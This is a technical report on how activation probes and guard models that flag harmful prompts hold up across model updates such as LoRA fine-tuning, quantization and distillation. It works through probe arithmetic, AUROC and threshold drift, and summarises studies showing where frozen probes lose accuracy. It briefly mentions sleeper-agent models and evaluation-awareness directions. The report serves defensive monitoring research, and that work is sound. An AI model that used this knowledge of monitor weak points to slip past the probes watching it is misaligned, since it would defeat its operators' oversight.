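# Portability of activation probes across model updates, versions and deployment settings

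## What activation probes and guard models read

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal states while the model processes text. It scores the text for some property, most often whether a user is asking for something harmful. A guard model is a separate classifier that makes the same kind of judgement from the text alone. Companies that offer language models to the public use these detectors to catch misuse, because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not stop every determined user. In this report, the monitored model is the model being protected, and the operator is whoever runs the detector.

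A probe's weights are fitted to the activations of one particular model, and companies change their models often. A guard model reads text, which has the same form whichever model receives it. How much work a probe takes to maintain, and who can use one, depends on how much this difference matters in practice.

### From text to activations

Most current language models are transformers, neural networks built as a stack of similar layers. The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with an embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) learned in training. From then on every token has its own running vector, called the residual stream. Each layer updates that vector *h* twice, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) sets out:

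*h* ← *h* + attention(*h* and the vectors of all earlier tokens)

*h* ← *h* + MLP(*h*)

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small network inside the layer) works on one token's vector at a time, and researchers often treat it as the place where more abstract features form, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026). Both steps add their result to the running vector, so the stream is a channel that all layers share. Later papers credit this description to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for each possible next token.

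"Activation" can mean any number that a network computes on the way to its output, but in work on probes it usually means the residual-stream vector of one token at one layer. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, trained their probes on activations from Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters and publicly downloadable weights. Each residual-stream vector in that model holds 4,096 numbers.

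Whoever builds a probe has to choose which layer and token to read. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared layers by cross-validation and chose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. The last token in the prompt is a natural choice because its vector can draw on everything before it. In "How do I kill a Python process?", for example, a vector can reflect that the killing concerns software only once the model has read "Python". Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, reads the last token. Other researchers average over all tokens, but Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, note that a short dangerous passage in a long input then has little effect on the average. One of their remedies is to score every token separately, smooth the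 scores with a moving average and keep the highest value.

### Linear probes

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, traces the rise of probes to the years before 2020, when linguists and computer scientists trained small classifiers on a layer's activations to find out whether the layer carried information such as syntactic category or sentence length. Safety probes came later and use the same method with different labels.

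The commonest kind is linear. It computes a score

*s* = *w*·*h* + *b*

and flags the input if *s* is at or above a threshold *T*. Here *w* is a list of weights, one for each number in *h*; the dot product *w*·*h* multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results; *b* is a constant. With a toy activation of three numbers, *h* = (2, −1, 3), weights *w* = (0.5, 1, 0.4) and *b* = −0.2, the score is 1 − 1 + 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0, and a probe with *T* = 1.5 lets the input pass. Geometrically, *w* is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far along that direction an activation lies. Movement at right angles to *w* leaves the score unchanged.

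To find *w* and *b*, developers run labelled prompts through the model, store the activations and usually fit a logistic regression, as Das and Fioretto (2026), in *NeuroFilter*, do for prompts that try to extract private information. The fit converts each score into a probability σ(*s*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)) and minimises the sum of

−[*y* log σ(*s*) + (1 − *y*) log(1 − σ(*s*))]

over the training prompts, where *y* is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a benign one. The loss is large when a harmful prompt scores low or a benign one scores high.

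Many probes standardise the activation before scoring it. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, take each entry of *h*, subtract its mean over the training prompts and divide by its standard deviation. The probe is still linear because the subtraction and division can be folded into *w* and *b*, but the means and standard deviations are additional values computed from one model's activations.

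Some probes are built differently. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi feed the activation into a six-layer network with 12.6 million parameters. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, compute *w* without fitting. They average the activations of ten texts that comply with a rule, do the same for ten that break it, and use the direction from the rule-breaking average to the compliant one as *w*. A high score then means compliance, so low scores are flagged instead of high ones.

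### Guard models

A guard model is typically a language model fine-tuned (trained further) on a large labelled corpus to recognise harmful text. *GLiGuard* (2026) lists Llama Guard, WildGuard, ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard among those that treat moderation as an instruction-following task and sort text into a fixed list of harm categories. Guard models vary widely in size. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 has 86 million parameters and its Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion, according to *AprielGuard* (2025).

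Operators can place a guard model at two points. A prompt filter checks what the user sends before it reaches the monitored model, and a response filter checks the answer before it reaches the user. Each check is a separate run of the guard.

A guard built from a language model computes its own activations as it reads, but its verdict does not use the monitored model's activations. Llama Guard 3, for example, is a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Researchers therefore call guard models black-box detectors and probes white-box detectors. ShieldHead belongs with the probes, although its name resembles that of the guard model ShieldGemma, because it attaches a classifier to the hidden states of the dialogue model itself.

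### Error rates and AUROC

Both kinds of detector produce scores or flags, and the same measures apply to both. The table lists nine invented prompts with scores a probe might assign them, from highest to lowest.

| Prompt | Label | Score *s* | Flagged at *T* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an email that tricks people into giving me their bank login | harmful | 3.1 | yes |
| List the steps for making a nerve agent at home | harmful | 2.6 | yes |
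| How do banks recognise phishing emails? | benign | 2.2 | yes |
| How do I read my ex's messages without her noticing? | harmful | 1.9 | yes |
| How do I kill a Python process? | benign | 0.9 | no |
| For my novel, explain exactly how the thief disables this alarm model | harmful | 0.4 | no |
| I forgot my own phone's PIN; what now? | benign | −0.3 | no |
| Suggest a name for a grey cat | benign | −2.4 | no |
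| Convert three miles to kilometres | benign | −3.0 | no |

The true-positive rate is the share of harmful prompts that the detector flags, here three of four, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign prompts that it flags, here one of five, or 20%. The two rates at a given threshold make up the detector's operating point. Raising *T* to 2.5 moves the operating point to 50% and 0%, and lowering *T* to 0 moves the operating point to 100% and 40%.

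AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores rank prompts, without depending on any one threshold. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. AUROC is also the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a randomly chosen benign one. The table contains 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, and the harmful prompt scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. Random scores would give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

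AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on where the threshold falls among them. Adding 1 to all nine scores in the table leaves AUROC at 0.85, but it moves the Python question above *T* = 1.5 and doubles the false-positive rate to 40%.

AUROC also gives weight to thresholds that no operator would choose. Almost all traffic on a public service is benign, and a service that receives a million benign prompts a day would wrongly flag 10,000 of them even at a false-positive rate of 1%. Operators therefore care about the far left of the curve, where false-positive rates are low. Shire and Kim pick *T* as the lowest score that flags at most 1% of a set of benign calibration prompts; with 1,000 such prompts, *T* lies near the tenth-highest score. On a common safety dataset, their probe for Mistral-7B had an AUROC of 0.917 but caught only 39.6% of harmful prompts at that threshold. At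 the same false-positive rate, the best probe of McKenzie and colleagues caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best language model judging the text caught 55%. They concluded that neither the probes nor most of the language models they tested could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. Cunningham and colleagues therefore compute the area on a logarithmic scale, over false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%.

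### How a model changes

A checkpoint is a saved version of a model's weights, the numbers set by training. Developers usually release a base checkpoint, trained to continue text, and an instruct checkpoint, trained further to answer requests, and later replace both with new versions.

Fine-tuning means training an existing checkpoint further on new data, for instance to make it follow instructions or handle a company's documents. It can change every weight in the model.

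Training a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter takes fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning. It leaves the original weight matrix *W* unchanged and trains a small correction, the product *BA* of two thin matrices, so that the model computes with *W* + *BA*. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 16, the correction has about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in *W*. A runtime adapter stays in a separate file, and the serving software applies it on each request. A merged adapter has been permanently added to *W* by the developer. The two should give the same activations apart from rounding.

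Quantization stores a model's weights, and sometimes its activations, with fewer bits, commonly 8 or 4 instead of 16. This saves memory and computation but introduces small rounding errors throughout the network. QLoRA combines the two techniques by training an adapter on top of a quantized model.

An update is any of these changes made after developers train the probe. The operator can then keep *w*, *b* and *T* unchanged (a frozen probe) or train a new probe on the updated model's activations (a refit probe).

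### The argument from portability

Developers want probes because the monitored model has already computed its activations while answering, so reading them takes almost no extra compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives this reuse as the reason probes need far less compute than a second language model.

One argument against using probes, despite the saving, is that they are not portable. *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026), a paper that presents a guard model, argues that probes are tightly coupled to one language model and cannot protect closed models or a mixture of models from different suppliers, whereas a standalone guard can. The conclusion is that an operator who changes models often, or does not control them, should rely on a guard model. The full argument has six premises.

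1. **Developers fit a probe to one model's activations.** The values of *w*, *b* and *T* all come from running prompts through a single checkpoint. Duan describes activation monitors as tied to the "representation geometry" of that checkpoint, meaning the way it arranges its vectors.

2. **Updates change those activations.** An activation depends on the text and on the weights. When the weights change, the same prompt produces a different *h*, and the frozen probe multiplies its old *w* by new numbers.

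3. **Each update therefore obliges the operator to retrain the probe or transfer it.** To transfer a probe is to carry it over to the changed model by some correction, without training it from the beginning. Das and Fioretto, as Shire and Kim report, advise developers to retrain probes after fine-tuning and to recalibrate them after model updates.

4. **That work is a real burden.** The operator needs labelled prompts, a run of those prompts through the new checkpoint, a new fit, a new threshold and a test of the result. The bill comes again with every update, and it grows with the number of probes and of model variants in service.

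5. **Only those with white-box access can run a probe.** White-box access is the ability to read a model's weights and activations. A customer who reaches a model through a company's programming interface sends text and receives text, and so has no *h* to score. Khatri and colleagues, who favour probes, grant that external guards are the best that anyone with black-box access can do.

6. **A guard model reads text and escapes all of this.** The operator can leave the guard in place when the model behind it changes, and can put one guard in front of many models, closed ones included. Duan, whose own work is on probes, likewise calls text-level guardrails easier to reuse across models.

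## Why a probe is tied to the model it was trained on

Developers derive a probe's weights, constant and threshold from one checkpoint, as premise 1 states. The same numbers could work on another model if it represented harmfulness in the same pattern of entries of *h*. Separately trained models generally don't share this pattern, but versions of one model mostly do, so the premise is weaker for them.

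### Coordinates in separately trained models

Some probes cannot be applied to another model because the two models' activations differ in length. The residual stream holds 2,048 numbers per token in Qwen2.5-3B and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, so the dot product *w*·*h* is undefined when *w* comes from one model and *h* from the other. Models also differ in depth, so if a probe was fitted at layer 20 of one model, that layer may have no obvious counterpart in another.

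A probe can fail on another model even when both models' residual streams have the same width. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, point out that such streams can use different bases, meaning different sets of axes for the same information. The toy probe from the previous section, with *w* = (0.5, 1, 0.4) and *b* = −0.2, gave the activation (2, −1, 3) a score of 1.0 and did not flag the prompt. If a second model holds the same three values in another order, as (3, 2, −1), the score becomes 1.5 + 2 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 2.9, and the probe flags the prompt. The second model still holds all the information, and reordering the probe's weights to match would return the score to 1.0.

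Reordering is a simple case of rotation, and a transformer works equally well under any rotation of its residual stream. A layer reads the stream by multiplying the activation vector *h* by a weight matrix *W*. If *Q* is a rotation, then (*WQ*⁻¹)(*Qh*) = *Wh*, so a network with rotated activations and matching weights computes exactly the same outputs. Because training starts from random weights and optimizes only the outputs, nothing in it makes two separate runs use the same axes.

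Bakker and Louizos tested whether probes trained on one model work on another. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, the only two of their six main models with the same width (4,096) and number of layers (32). They trained linear probes at layer 25 of each model and applied them, unchanged, to the other model's activations at that layer. Some probes predicted which option the model would choose in a multiple-choice question, or which option was correct. Others predicted whether Llama Guard 3 would label the model's answer to a prompt unsafe. On the other model, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.480 on the questions and 0.497 on the safety task, both close to chance. Probes tested on the model they were trained on averaged 0.966 on the questions across the six models.

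Individual AUROCs on the questions ranged from 0.196 to 0.695, some with standard errors above 0.15. The probe that scored 0.196 did worse than chance, ranking most pairs in the wrong order. A likely explanation is that an unrelated direction still aligns slightly with or against the target model's own direction by chance, and that these alignments cancel out over many tasks. Without labels, an operator cannot tell whether a given probe's direction aligns with or against the target model's. The models did share the information, since the average on the questions rose to 0.940 when Bakker and Louizos described each activation by its angles to a fixed set of example prompts instead of by its raw entries. One pair of models is a small sample, but it is the pair on which an unmodified probe was most likely to work.

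### Versions that share their starting weights

An updated model starts with the old model's weights, so it also starts with the same activation axes. Duan defines an update as a change that keeps the architecture and the tokenizer interface, so layer 12 is the same place in the network before and after. Fine-tuning changes the weights, but there is no reason for it to rearrange the whole residual stream.

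How far the activations move depends on the training. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, used cosine similarity to compare the activations of base models with those of models trained from them. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In a preliminary run, checkpoints trained from a base model by reinforcement learning alone had activations with a mean similarity of at least 0.9998 to the base model's on the same prompts. For distilled models, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning base models on 800,000 samples curated with its reasoning model R1, the similarity was between 0.79 and 0.96.

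Other evidence also suggests that transfer depends on a shared base model. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), whom Tsatsos cites, looked for directions that reveal "sleeper agents", models with deliberately planted hidden behaviour. The directions transferred between sleeper agents with the same base model, even when their hidden goals differed, but not between different base models. Bakker and Louizos found that probes performed at chance between Llama and Mistral. When they fine-tuned a Qwen model to refuse harmful requests and kept the old probe, AUROC fell by an average of only 0.05 to 0.10.

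Releases in the same product line may or may not share weights. Shire and Kim had to exclude the step from Gemma-2 to Gemma-3 because the width changes. Their frozen probe still worked when moved from Qwen2-7B-Instruct to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with AUROC falling from 0.979 to 0.975. Two unrelated training runs would be unlikely to produce that result, so these two Qwen releases presumably share most of their coordinates.

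### Erasure, rotation and shift

An update can damage a frozen probe in three ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

A model update can erase the signal that a probe detects at a given layer. No linear probe at that layer can then separate the activations of harmful prompts from those of benign ones, so retraining the probe there does not help.

A model update can rotate the signal. The two classes remain as far apart as before, but the direction that separates them changes, and the frozen probe still measures along the old one. Refitting the probe finds the new direction.

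An update can also shift and rescale the scores. If it adds the same vector *δ* to every activation, every score changes by *w*·*δ*. More generally, each score *s* may become *a*·*s* + *c*, with *a* above zero. AUROC stays the same, as in the earlier example of nine prompts, but the share of prompts above *T* changes. In one case, Shire and Kim recorded a rise in the false-positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12% while AUROC moved by less than 0.006.

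Three measurements on the updated model tell the cases apart:

| What the update did | AUROC of a refit probe | AUROC of the frozen probe | False-positive rate at the old threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased the signal | falls | falls | may change |
| Rotated the signal | stays high | falls | may change |
| Shifted or rescaled the scores | stays high | stays high | usually changes |

The frozen probe's AUROC alone cannot distinguish erasure from rotation, because both shrink the gap between the classes along *w*. Changing the threshold does not restore that gap. Shire and Kim cite a test by Varshney on constructed scores, in which re-fitting the threshold recovered most of the accuracy lost to a uniform shift but less than half of the accuracy lost to a weakened signal.

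Real updates can combine all three effects. A poor refit is also weaker evidence of erasure than the table suggests. A linear refit at one layer misses a signal that has moved to another layer or become non-linear, and a refit may fail simply because it used too few labelled prompts. A good refit, by contrast, shows that the signal is still there. Duan found that refitting probes recovered most of the performance lost to updates, and concluded that the signal had drifted rather than vanished.

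### A rotation worked through

This illustration uses invented numbers. Benign and harmful activations form two round clouds with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Their means lie 4 standard deviations apart along the unit vector *w*, and the benign mean has a score of 0. An update then rotates the line between the means by an angle *θ* and leaves the benign mean in place.

Along the old direction, the harmful mean now lies at 4 cos *θ*. The spread is still 1, because a round cloud has the same width from every side. Take one random harmful and one random benign prompt. The difference between their scores follows a bell curve with mean 4 cos *θ* and standard deviation √2, and AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

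AUROC = Φ(4 cos *θ* / √2)

Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Tsatsos derives the same relation for any distance between the means. The last column of the table uses a threshold of 2.33, which flags 1% of benign prompts at every angle because the benign scores do not change.

| Angle *θ* | Gap along *w* | AUROC, frozen probe | AUROC, refit probe | Harmful prompts the frozen probe flags |
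|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 4.00 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 95% |
| 30° | 3.46 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 87% |
| 45° | 2.83 | 0.977 | 0.998 | 69% |
| 60° | 2.00 | 0.921 | 0.998 | 37% |
| 75° | 1.04 | 0.768 | 0.998 | 10% |
| 90° | 0.00 | 0.500 | 0.998 | 1% |

The cosine falls slowly at first, so a rotation of 30° barely affects the ranking. The detection rate drops at much smaller rotations than AUROC does. At 60°, AUROC is still fairly high at 0.92, but the probe misses nearly two-thirds of the harmful prompts.

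### Whether the angle predicts failure

If real activations behaved like these clouds, a developer could measure the angle after each update and calculate how much it had damaged the probe. Tsatsos tested this idea on four base models, each with two successors, the R1 distillation and the developer's own instruct version. The prompts came from XSTest, which has 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, with the same alarming words in both classes. Tsatsos trained a probe on each base model, ran it unchanged on both successors, and then trained a new probe on each successor for comparison. The table shows the angle between the old and new "safety directions", each of which runs from the average safe activation to the average unsafe one.

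| Base model | Successor | Angle | AUROC, probe on base model | AUROC, frozen probe on successor | AUROC, refit probe on successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | instruct | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | instruct | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
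| Qwen2.5-14B | distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | instruct | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | instruct | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

Tsatsos finds no clear relation between the angle and the change in AUROC, and calls the angle a poor guide. In the table, larger angles do tend to go with smaller gains or slight losses (the correlation over the eight rows is about −0.8). But the changes are tiny, most lie within the margin of error, and the distilled models account for most of the large angles. The successors also differ in how separable their classes are, since every refit probe scores higher than the original probe did on its base model. A fairer measure of the effect of rotation is therefore how far the frozen probe falls short of the refit one. This shortfall has almost no relation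 to the angle (the correlation is about 0.15).

The cloud formula also overstates the loss on the distilled models. For distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with a refit AUROC of 0.881 and an angle of 34.9°, the formula predicts an AUROC of about 0.83 for the frozen probe, but the probe reached 0.875. Across the four distilled models, the frozen probe kept 88% to 98% of the separation between the classes, compared with the 82% to 86% predicted from the cosine. Part of the rotation may be at right angles to *w*, where it cannot affect the score. Tsatsos treats this as exploratory, and on the instruct models the frozen probe kept more separation than predicted in some cases and less in others.

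All eight angles lie between 17° and 35°, where the formula predicts modest losses, so the experiment provides no evidence that a probe would still work after a rotation of 60° or more.

The measured angle depends on how it is calculated. Tsatsos first divided each entry of both models' activations by the base model's standard deviation for that entry. Without that step, a few entries with very large values dominate the result, and for one model the cosine ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts were averaged. Comparing the weights of the frozen and refit probes gave cosines of 0.67 to 0.77 on the distilled models, or angles of 39° to 48°, well above those in the table. Some of that difference comes from the fitting, because two regularised probes can differ even when the underlying directions agree.

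A large angle also doesn't necessarily mean that an update affected safety in particular. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". Distillation rotated them roughly as much as the safety direction, and it rotated the direction for prompt length further in every family.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found similar angles for a different property in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. They computed a direction that separates test prompts from prompts in ordinary use, and recomputed it at each training stage of OLMo-3, a model family with public intermediate checkpoints. Among the three later stages (supervised fine-tuning, preference training and the final reasoning model), the directions had cosines of at least 0.998, or angles under 4°. Between the base model and those stages, the cosine was only 0.72 for the 7-billion-parameter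 model and 0.83 for the 32-billion-parameter model, or about 44° and 34°. Nearly all the rotation therefore happened between the base model and supervised fine-tuning. The AUROC of the recomputed directions also rose in that step, meaning that they separated the two kinds of prompt better.

A small angle between the old and new probe directions does not show that the old probe still works either, because a uniform shift in its scores can change its error rates while the angle stays at zero. Measuring the angle also saves no work. To compute the new direction, a developer has to run labelled prompts through the updated model, and the same run gives the frozen probe's AUROC and error rates directly.

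## Which updates make a frozen probe rank worse

Duan ran this direct test with two models and twelve updates. Premise 2 is true in that every update changes the activations, but this counts against probes only if the change makes them perform worse. In Duan's results, whether it does depends on the kind of update and on what the probe detects. Losses in this section are in AUROC unless stated otherwise.

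### Duan's benchmark

The models are Google's Gemma-2-2B-it and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with about 2 and 7 billion parameters. Duan trained linear probes on them for four tasks:

- harmfulness: telling harmful prompts from benign ones in WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset
- privacy: telling texts that contain personal data from texts that do not
- refusal-compliance: telling the unsafe prompts in XSTest from the safe prompts that resemble them
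- high-stakes: telling high-stakes situations from low-stakes ones in synthetic prompts built from templates

Each probe reads the last token of the chat-formatted prompt at one of six layers (4, 8, 12, 16, 20 or 24). For every task and layer, Duan trained five probes, each on a different random 85% of the training prompts, to see how much the results depend on the training sample. Two models, four tasks, twelve updates, six layers and five probes make 2,880 combinations, or cells. Three of the quantized versions were available only for Qwen, which removes 360 cells and leaves 2,520.

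Duan fixed the criteria before the full run. A big drop is a loss of at least 0.05 AUROC on the same test prompts. An operational failure is an AUROC below 0.70 after the update. Duan counted only probes with an AUROC of at least 0.75 before the update, so every operational failure is also a big drop. A probe that falls from 0.98 to 0.91 has a big drop but is still usable by this standard, while one that falls from 0.80 to 0.68 has failed.

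| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization to INT8 or NF4 | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantization (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations (W8A8) | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA adapter applied at runtime | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA adapter merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
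| QLoRA adapter | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

INT8 is an 8-bit format and NF4 is a 4-bit format. GPTQ and AWQ use sample data to decide how to round the weights, and W8A8 uses 8 bits for both weights and activations. The contrast between quantization and fine-tuning holds if the cutoff of 0.05 is changed to any value from 0.03 to 0.07. Across that range, the share of big drops stays below 7% for quantization as a whole and above 35% for each kind of adapter.

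The evidence is weaker than the number of cells suggests. Many cells share a model, an update and a set of test prompts, and all the fine-tuning results come from four adapters per model. Duan calculates confidence intervals (40% to 47% for LoRA, for example) as if the cells were independent, so the intervals are probably too narrow. Duan trained the safety adapter three times with different random seeds, and the median loss varied by at most 0.024 between runs. This rules out a single unusual adapter as the cause of the loss, although 0.024 is more than half the typical loss of 0.04. The study is also a preprint, and both models are far smaller than those used in commercial services.

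### Why quantization alone is mild

Quantization methods are designed to keep a model's outputs the same. Duan suggests that doing so also preserves most of the arrangement of activations that a probe relies on. Fine-tuning, by contrast, is meant to change how the model responds.

The difference plausibly comes from how each update changes the dot product. If rounding adds a small error vector *e* to an activation, the score changes by *w*·*e*. The errors in thousands of entries have mixed signs, so most of them cancel in the sum. An adapter adds *BAh*, and training sets *B* and *A* so that this addition has a consistent effect on the output. If the addition's component along *w* varies between prompts, it can reorder the scores. Duan did not test this explanation, because the benchmark records where probes fail and not which internal directions change.

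An experiment with random noise is consistent with this. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, trained probes to predict whether a model will answer a benchmark question correctly. When they added random noise to every weight of OLMo-3-7B, at 20% of the typical size of the weights, the model's average benchmark score fell from 0.50 to 0.29, but the frozen probe's AUROC fell only from 0.789 to 0.760. This result is only loosely comparable to results from linear classifiers, because their probe is a small transformer that reads many layers.

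Das and Fioretto also tested probes on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct at 4, 8 and 16 bits. At each precision, the probes classified every test prompt correctly in the middle layers. They do not say whether they used one probe for all three precisions or trained a new one for each. Their result therefore shows that the signal remains after quantization, but the evidence that a frozen probe can still detect it comes from Duan.

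### Adapters at runtime, merged and on a quantized base

Duan included merged adapters as a control, since they should give the same activations as runtime adapters. Across 720 matched pairs, the median difference in AUROC is zero, and a big drop appears with one version but not the other in only three cells. The change in the weights damages the probe, so keeping the adapter in a separate file doesn't protect it.

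QLoRA has the worst results in the benchmark, although the NF4 format it uses does little harm by itself. Duan concludes that training on a quantized base is riskier than quantization alone. The comparison with ordinary LoRA is less clear, because Duan trained LoRA adapters on three kinds of data (general instructions, safety, and rewriting text to remove personal data) but the QLoRA adapter only on safety data. Some of the gap between 54% and 43% could therefore come from the data instead of the quantized base. QLoRA and LoRA also have the same rate of operational failures and mostly break the same combinations of task and layer.

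Quantization does little damage to a frozen probe's ranking at any of the six layers, but adapters damage it at most of them, with QLoRA worst in the middle of the network. A developer therefore cannot avoid the problem just by reading an earlier or later layer.

### Which probes lose most

The same updates affected the four tasks very differently:

| Task | Median AUROC before | Median change | Big drops | Operational failures | Separation lost (estimate) |
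|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% | 31% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% | 12% |
| High-stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% | 12% |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% | 8% |

The last column is this report's estimate, not Duan's, of how much of the separation between the two classes the frozen probe has lost. It applies the cloud formula from the previous section to the medians. The estimate is useful because AUROC near 1 changes little even when separation falls a lot. By the formula, a probe that starts at 0.993 must lose about 35% of its separation before its AUROC falls by 0.05, compared with only 19% for a probe that starts at 0.848. Weak probes therefore meet the criterion for a big drop after a smaller loss of separation. Measured by separation, the harmfulness and high-stakes probes do equally badly, the refusal-compliance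 probe does only somewhat better, and the privacy probe still stands out.

These rates also understate the risk for an operator who fine-tunes, because a third of the cells are quantization cells, which account for only 16 of the 768 big drops. The counts imply big drops in at least 82% of fine-tuned cells for privacy, about half for harmfulness, 31% for high-stakes and at most 12% for refusal-compliance.

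Duan offers two possible reasons for the privacy probe's weakness. First, the property is narrow, since it concerns a few concrete pieces of personal data in otherwise similar text, and the model may encode it along directions that vary little and that training easily displaces. Second, two of the seven fine-tuning updates trained the model on how to handle personal data. That training data cannot be the whole explanation, because in a smaller set of tests with three updates, including safety training, the privacy probes lost between 0.13 and 0.15 under each update.

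Training a model on a behaviour does not necessarily break the probe for that behaviour. The refusal-compliance probe remained comparatively stable under the safety adapters, which were trained on refusals and safe answers.

The high-stakes task is synthetic, and Duan treats its rate as a diagnostic, not as an estimate for real traffic. Without this task, the rate of big drops rises to 48% for LoRA and 59% for QLoRA. The refusal-compliance rate comes from the smallest test set and is the noisiest of the four.

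### Whether the signal survives

Duan refit probes in 42 cells, and the median refit probe regained 98.1% of the lost AUROC, which suggests that the signal usually drifts rather than vanishes. If a frozen probe had fallen from 0.95 to 0.85, for example, a typical refit probe would score about 0.948. The later repairs in the same study also worked because the signal survived. However, little can be inferred about the worst cells from a median, and the 42 cells are a small part of the grid.

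Duan also checked whether the losses came from reading the end of the prompt. In twelve cells, probes that read the model's response lost 0.082, compared with 0.030 for probes that read the prompt. The sample is tiny, but it gives no reason to think that probes that read the response lose less.

Probes can decay much faster than in Duan's benchmark. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probes fitted to a model still in training fell to near chance within 1,500 more training steps. A linear map plus a constant, fitted without labels, restored them in all nine cases tested, so here too the signal had moved rather than disappeared.

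The same paper also reports a case of real erasure. Its training objective rewarded the model for making its internal state resemble a reconstruction of that state, which removed whatever the reconstruction could not capture. Even new probes trained on the resulting model lost accuracy. Few operators would train a deployed model this way, but the case shows that a developer cannot assume the signal will survive every training objective.

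### Probes that held up better

Tsatsos's probes lost at most 0.011 on XSTest when moved from base models to their successors. On a separate set of prompts not used in training, mostly from OR-Bench, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. None of the sixteen averages comes near Duan's criterion for a big drop. Tsatsos's distillation is a much heavier intervention than Duan's rank-16 adapter, so the amount of training cannot explain why Duan found more damage.

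The difference in task explains much of the gap between Tsatsos's and Duan's results. Tsatsos trained on XSTest, the dataset behind Duan's refusal-compliance probe, which was the only probe in Duan's benchmark that fine-tuning rarely harmed. The two studies therefore roughly agree where they overlap, but Tsatsos's result doesn't show that a privacy probe would keep working after fine-tuning.

It is harder to say what makes a task stable. Duan suspects that features close to the surface of the text are easy to displace, but Tsatsos's probes also depend partly on surface wording. On the OR-Bench prompts, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUROC of 0.669, only slightly above the 0.640 of a classifier that used only character sequences. That probe still gained 0.042 when moved to the distilled model and 0.024 when moved to the instruct model.

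Das and Fioretto provide a sharper contrast, because one of their tests uses the same pair of models as Tsatsos. They trained a probe at each layer of a base model to recognise prompts that try to extract an insurance customer's private data, then applied the probes to the instruct version. From Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accuracy fell at most layers but stayed high at several later ones. They report similar results from Qwen2.5-14B to its instruct version, the pair on which Tsatsos's probe gained 0.027.

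Since the update is the same in both studies, the difference must come from the task or from how each study measured it. Das and Fioretto's task also concerns privacy, but it is to classify the user's intent rather than to detect personal data in the text. They report accuracy, which depends on the threshold, unlike AUROC. But the gap between the scores of malicious and benign prompts also became noisier, which suggests that the ranking got worse too. They show results for every layer, whereas Tsatsos used the layers that worked best on the base model.

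### Where in the prompt the probe reads

The studies also differ in which tokens the probe read. Duan's probe read the last token of a chat-formatted prompt, which usually belongs to the formatting around the user's text. Tsatsos fed the models text without chat formatting and averaged over the last eight tokens, so the probe read the user's own words.

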